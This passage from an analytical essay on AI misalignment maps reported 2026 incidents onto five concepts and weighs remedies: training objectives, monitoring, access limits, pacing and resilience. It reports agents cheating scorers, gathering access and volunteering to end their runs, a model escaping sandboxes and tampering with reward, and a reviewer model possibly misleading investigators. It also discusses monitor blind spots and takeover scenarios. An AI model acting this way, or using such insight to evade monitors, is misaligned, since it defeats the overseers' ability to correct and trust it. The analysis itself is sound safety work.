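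### The incidents under five concepts

| Concept | Does it count? | How serious is it? | What to investigate next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected optimization | Yes at both companies | High, since the same training shapes other work | Which training tasks reward cheating, and whether agents stop when a task is impossible |
| Power-seeking | Yes at OpenAI; weaker at Anthropic, where Claude sought only what its exercise seemed to need | High if agents want access beyond the task | Whether agents keep or reuse access once the task is over |
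| Oversight subversion | Yes at OpenAI; Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight | High at OpenAI, uncertain at Anthropic | Whether agents would deceive people as well as scorers |
| Loss of control | Yes at OpenAI, temporarily; disputed at Anthropic | Limited, because people recovered control | How long it takes a warning to reach someone who can stop a run |
| Disempowerment | No | Low for now | How far people depend on AI to find out what AI has done |

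Misdirected optimization has the best support, because Anthropic tested it as a cause by training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in July. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

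The case for power-seeking depends on how far the agents' aims extended. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account. The group of agents at OpenAI gathered access more broadly, but a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Nobody knows whether they would have given up their access after passing the test. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

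Self-preservation explains the OpenAI incident poorly. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that the others could learn about the scorer. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left or no hope of passing. Such agents had little to lose, so their sacrifice is weaker evidence of loyalty to the group than it seems.

The Anthropic incidents are hardest to judge as oversight subversion. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. This counts as subversion if the effect on the monitor is enough. Otherwise, it depends on whether Mythos 5 believed the environment was simulated. The model more readily admitted possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, which suggests some concealment. But Anthropic found the model's answers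 inconsistent and the evidence from its internal activity weak.

Whether the incidents count as loss of control depends less on what the agents believed than on when people knew of a problem and tried to intervene. OpenAI tried to correct the problem in early July, and the correction failed within days. At Anthropic, nobody knew there was anything to stop, so nobody tried. A definition that requires resistance to a human command would exclude the Anthropic cases, while one based on whether people could reliably have intervened might include them. On Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, all the incidents are probably deviations, since no reported damage comes near $1.4 billion.

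A reader concerned with disempowerment would look at the investigation itself. METR had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Its investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They judged that people could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI.

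## The interventions each concept recommends

After the July 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they trained their models, added monitors and tightened the limits on what agents could access. A company can do all of this at once, but it still has to decide where to spend most of its time and money. That decision depends partly on its concept of misalignment, because each concept suggests a different step at which people could interrupt the takeover.

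### Changing the objective

Someone concerned with misdirected optimization would intervene during training, because that is when the seed AI gets its wrong goal. One option is to stop scoring the AI only on outcomes. Marklund and colleagues contrast outcome-based objectives with objectives that score an AI's actions directly, for example by training it to imitate people. An AI that imitated good engineers would not loosen a power grid's safety limits to reduce outages, because good engineers don't do that. But an AI that imitated people would also struggle to solve problems that people can't yet solve, such as curing a disease with no known cure.

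Developers could instead keep an outcome-based objective and limit how hard the AI optimizes for it. In the Marklund model, the right limit on capability both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results. For example, suppose an AI scores 1,000 plans, and the top-scoring plan is catastrophic while the other 999 are harmless. Always picking the top plan causes the catastrophe, but picking at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans has only a 1% chance of causing it and still yields a plan from the top tenth. Over 100 separate decisions like this, however, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

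A good enough objective prevents a sudden takeover because it gives the AI no reason to attempt one. But if developers get the objective slightly wrong, they may not find out until the AI is too strong to correct. In a gradual handover, better objectives help if AIs are pursuing measurable proxies for what people care about, but much less if each AI already does what its owner wants.

### Shaping motives and options

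For power-seeking, the crucial step is the AI's choice between taking over and continuing to cooperate. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to influence that choice. Motivation control shapes what the AI wants, and option control shapes what it can do and what would happen if it tried to take over. People prevent theft in both ways, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making it hard to steal.

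Carlsmith thinks that discussions of alignment focus too much on the extremes, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or safeguards that could contain an AI with the worst possible motives. A moderate amount of each may be enough. Take the earlier invented example, in which the AI values the world after a takeover at 100, its best peaceful option at 90 and a failed attempt at −200:

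| Safeguards | Chance of success | Dislike of the means | Value of an attempt | Does the AI try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 5 | 92.1 | Yes |
| Better security | 0.985 | 5 | 90.6 | Yes |
| Better motives | 0.99 | 6 | 91.1 | Yes |
| Both | 0.985 | 6 | 89.6 | No |

The two improvements bring the value of an attempt below 90 only when combined. Nobody could measure these numbers in a real AI, so developers wouldn't know how close they were to the threshold.

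Both methods have to work before the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get around most security and many of its own scruples. Other powerful AIs might help stop any single AI from getting that far ahead, but Carlsmith warns that they could join forces with it, or each stop working for people.

In a gradual handover, no AI is considering a takeover, so giving AIs better motives would change little. Restricting what AIs can do might still slow the handover, but only if the restrictions also covered ordinary, obedient systems.

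### Protecting monitoring and correction

In Bostrom's scenario, researchers release the AI because it behaved well in the sandbox. Anyone worried about oversight subversion would want better evidence before the release, from checks the AI cannot influence.

Several checks are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. Both will miss the same action 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they share a blind spot. The Anthropic monitor shared a blind spot of this kind with Mythos 5, because it would have accepted the model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation.

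Outside evaluators can provide a more independent check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. The first results are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators saw extensive private data and could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. As a result, outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

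On the strategic route to the treacherous turn, good oversight might expose the AI's hidden aim in time. On the discovery route, the AI has no hidden aim to find in the sandbox, so monitoring has to continue after release, while people can still act on what they see. In a gradual handover, oversight keeps each AI correctable, but perhaps nobody will want to correct an AI that is doing its job.

### Limiting access and planning for emergencies

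Release is also the decisive step for someone worried about loss of control, whatever the tests found. Stix and colleagues propose limits that people can impose without first settling which capabilities and tendencies make an AI dangerous. The limits apply to three things:

- Deployment context: what people use the AI for, and where. Power grids, armed forces and AI research are high-stakes.
- Affordances: the resources and opportunities that let the AI affect the world.
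- Permissions: what people authorise the AI to do with its affordances.

In the case of the coding agent that alters a power grid's simulator, the company would first recognise that the stakes are high and check how a failure could spread to other systems. It would then grant the agent only the permissions its task requires. The agent has to run the simulator but not change it. If it can't change the simulator, the tests will still reveal the danger of loosening the safety limits, even if the company didn't foresee that the agent might tamper with the simulator or write a perfect objective.

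Stix and colleagues warn that a highly advanced AI might manipulate people into giving it more access. Because even an aligned AI can malfunction, they also recommend emergency plans that are broad and easy to carry out. For the grid, a plan would have to specify who can disconnect the agent and how engineers would keep the power on without it.

Sandboxing an AI and restricting its permissions could prevent a sudden takeover by containing it or by denying it the means to take over after its release. But an AI that already has a decisive strategic advantage can break these restrictions. In a gradual handover, a different weakness is that limiting an AI to the access its task requires does not settle whether it should have the task. An AI that runs a tax office, for example, needs a great deal of access. People could refuse to give AI such tasks when they decide where to deploy it, but those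 who refuse may fall behind competitors.

### Preserving human influence

In Bostrom's story, the step that matters most for disempowerment comes before the seed AI exists, when large industries come to depend on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring and strengthening people's influence, limiting AI's influence, and finding out how to keep whole institutions aligned with human interests.

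Governments could track AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, or the fraction of major business decisions that AIs make. They could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Faster and more representative democratic processes would strengthen people's influence. People might also gain influence through AI delegates that argue for their interests and can keep up with other AIs.

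Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that keep people in charge may fall behind countries that don't. Other measures can move the problem from one part of society to another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they regain an income but depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Giving voters more power over the state would help, but it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural shifts, which AI may also be driving.

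This is the only one of the five remedies designed for gradual handover, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping such a handover. The remedy does less against a sudden takeover, because an AI with a decisive strategic advantage can ignore elections and taxes. But it could help before an AI gains that advantage. In AI 2027, Agent-5 would have found it harder to gain power as a trusted adviser if officials had relied on it less.

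| Concept | Step at which to intervene | Main remedy | Effect on sudden takeover | Effect on gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected optimization | Training gives the AI its goal | Better objectives or limited optimization | Prevents it if the objective is good enough; an unnoticed error could be fatal | Small if each AI does what its owner wants |
| Power-seeking | The AI compares takeover with cooperation | Shaping motives and options | Large before a decisive strategic advantage, uncertain after | Small, because no AI is trying to seize power |
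| Oversight subversion | Researchers test the AI in the sandbox | Protected monitoring and correction | Large if it exposes a hidden aim in time | Some, if people want to make corrections |
| Loss of control | Researchers release the AI | Limits on deployment, access and permissions, with emergency plans | Large before a decisive strategic advantage, small after | Moderate, if the limits survive competition |
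| Disempowerment | Institutions come to depend on AI | Preserving economic and political influence | Small, though it may slow the AI's rise | Potentially large, but nobody has a full plan |

### Limits on capability

Keeping AIs too weak to gain a decisive strategic advantage would help against the sudden takeover under all five concepts. A less capable AI finds fewer disastrous ways to satisfy a bad objective. It is less likely to succeed at a takeover, so it has less reason to try. It is also worse at fooling its overseers and easier to stop, and it can't overpower everyone else. Its goal may still be wrong, but people have time to notice and respond.

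Limited capability is already the main reason for thinking that current models are fairly safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic also thinks it very unlikely that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. But it claims only that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if they did. Anthropic had previously rated the overall risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document.

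In METR's October 2026 review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is better evidence of gaps in Anthropic's argument than of how dangerous the models were.

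If the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, it may not stay low. Nobody made them weak as a safeguard, and Anthropic lists a sudden change in capabilities as a limitation of its assessment. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Models that speed up AI research help make their successors more capable.

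Capability limits do less to prevent gradual handover, because AIs could replace most workers long before any of them could conquer the world. A limit that prevented only the takeover would still let companies automate one job after another with existing models. A limit could stop the handover on its own only by keeping AI too weak to compete with human workers, which would mean giving up much of AI's economic benefit. A looser limit might still slow the handover and give voters and governments more time to respond.

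### Remedies that conflict

Correcting an AI's visible misbehaviour can make it safer, but it can also remove the sign of a problem without removing the cause. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on a test that raised this problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. Newer models behaved better in later investigations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised they were being tested.

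Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 candidate models have a dangerous aim and a test catches 90 of them. If the developer discards those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 are dangerous, or about 1.1%. Suppose instead that the developer retrains the 90 until they pass, and that this removes the aim in half of them and only hides it in the rest. Then 55 of the 1,000 are still dangerous, or 5.5%, down from 10%. All 55 pass the test, so the developer may think no dangerous models remain.

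Discarding a model can waste months of expensive work, so developers have a strong incentive to retrain. With discipline, they can reduce the conflict by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to judge the result. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz highlighted Anthropic's disclosure that its training had put grading pressure on models' written reasoning. A model that learns to write reasoning that earns good grades may give monitors a less honest record of what it is doing.

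Another conflict concerns who controls the AI. Limits on access and a reliable off switch make an AI more obedient to whoever operates it. Chin and colleagues hold that control is relative to a group. If so, every remedy for loss of control may work perfectly for a few people who order an AI to take over the world. Human soldiers can refuse such an order. An AI that refused would protect everyone else, but its operators would not fully control it.

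Spreading authority among many people would make power harder to seize, but could delay a shutdown in an emergency. One compromise would be to let any of several independent bodies stop an AI, but require all of them to agree before anyone expanded its powers. This would cause more false alarms, and each body would need to understand the system well enough to make its own decision.

The interventions can also conflict when alignment succeeds. Gradual handover can happen even if every AI follows its instructions, and successful alignment might speed it up, because people delegate more to systems they trust. A company has little reason to keep human accountants once its AI accountant is cheap and never cheats. Alignment is still necessary, since AI delegates are useful only if they represent people faithfully, but it doesn't give people a reason to keep any of the work themselves.

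### Pacing or resilience

Two proposals from November 2026 suit different versions of the threat. Amodei wants legislation that covers risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside AI companies, and the pace of frontier development, and that limits how fast AI can improve itself. Governments could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

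These measures suit a danger much like the sudden takeover, in which one of a few leading developers makes a rapid advance that people may be unable to reverse. The waiting period would slow the process that could let a seed AI pull ahead, though it might be too short to reveal every problem. For example, one of the incidents in Anthropic's own tests happened in January 2026, but the company found it only after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

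In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race. The November proposals partly address this concern because they give governments a role, leave states free to pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported the positions on state law and liability but considered even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

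Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend mainly on aligning models or restricting access to them. They also criticise people who treat slower progress in capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly rejects the idea of AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

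Resilience works best against harm that people can notice and repair, such as a malfunction, a cyberattack or the accumulating damage in Kasirzadeh's scenario. It offers little protection from an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, because people would no longer have the power to organise a recovery.

It also fits gradual handover less well than one might expect. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop serving people. Some reforms could add to that risk. For example, Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether computer simulations could speed up drug testing. This could save many lives, but if reform also meant leaving approval decisions to AI, people would have less influence over medicine.

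Pacing and resilience are compatible. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slower change can provide valuable time, and Amodei wants slower progress so that risk prevention can keep up. They differ mainly on what to do first, which depends on how likely a decisive strategic advantage is. Someone who thinks one could arrive within a few years should prioritize pacing, because resilience would come too late.

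### Preparing for the worst case

One could argue that people should prepare for a sudden takeover and use the same remedies for milder cases, because safeguards that can stop a superhuman AI that hides its aims should also stop a weaker, clumsier one.

These remedies work for four of the six changed cases. Strict limits on access would hold back an AI that hides nothing, one that makes a clumsy attempt at takeover, and one that wants to rule people for their own good. Emergency plans made for a takeover would also help during a malfunction. But the remedies fail when a small group orders the takeover, or when obedient AIs gradually replace people, because the AI obeys its operators in both cases. These are different dangers, and they could leave people just as powerless.

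Cost is a problem even where the argument works. Suppose strict safeguards would prevent 95% of serious accidents, but only 20% of developers can afford them. If all developers would otherwise cause the same number of accidents, the strict safeguards would prevent 19% of the total. Moderate safeguards that prevent 60% and reach 80% of developers would prevent 48%. The moderate safeguards are clearly better for accidents that people can repair, but neither kind would be enough for the sudden takeover, because a single unprotected developer could cause it.
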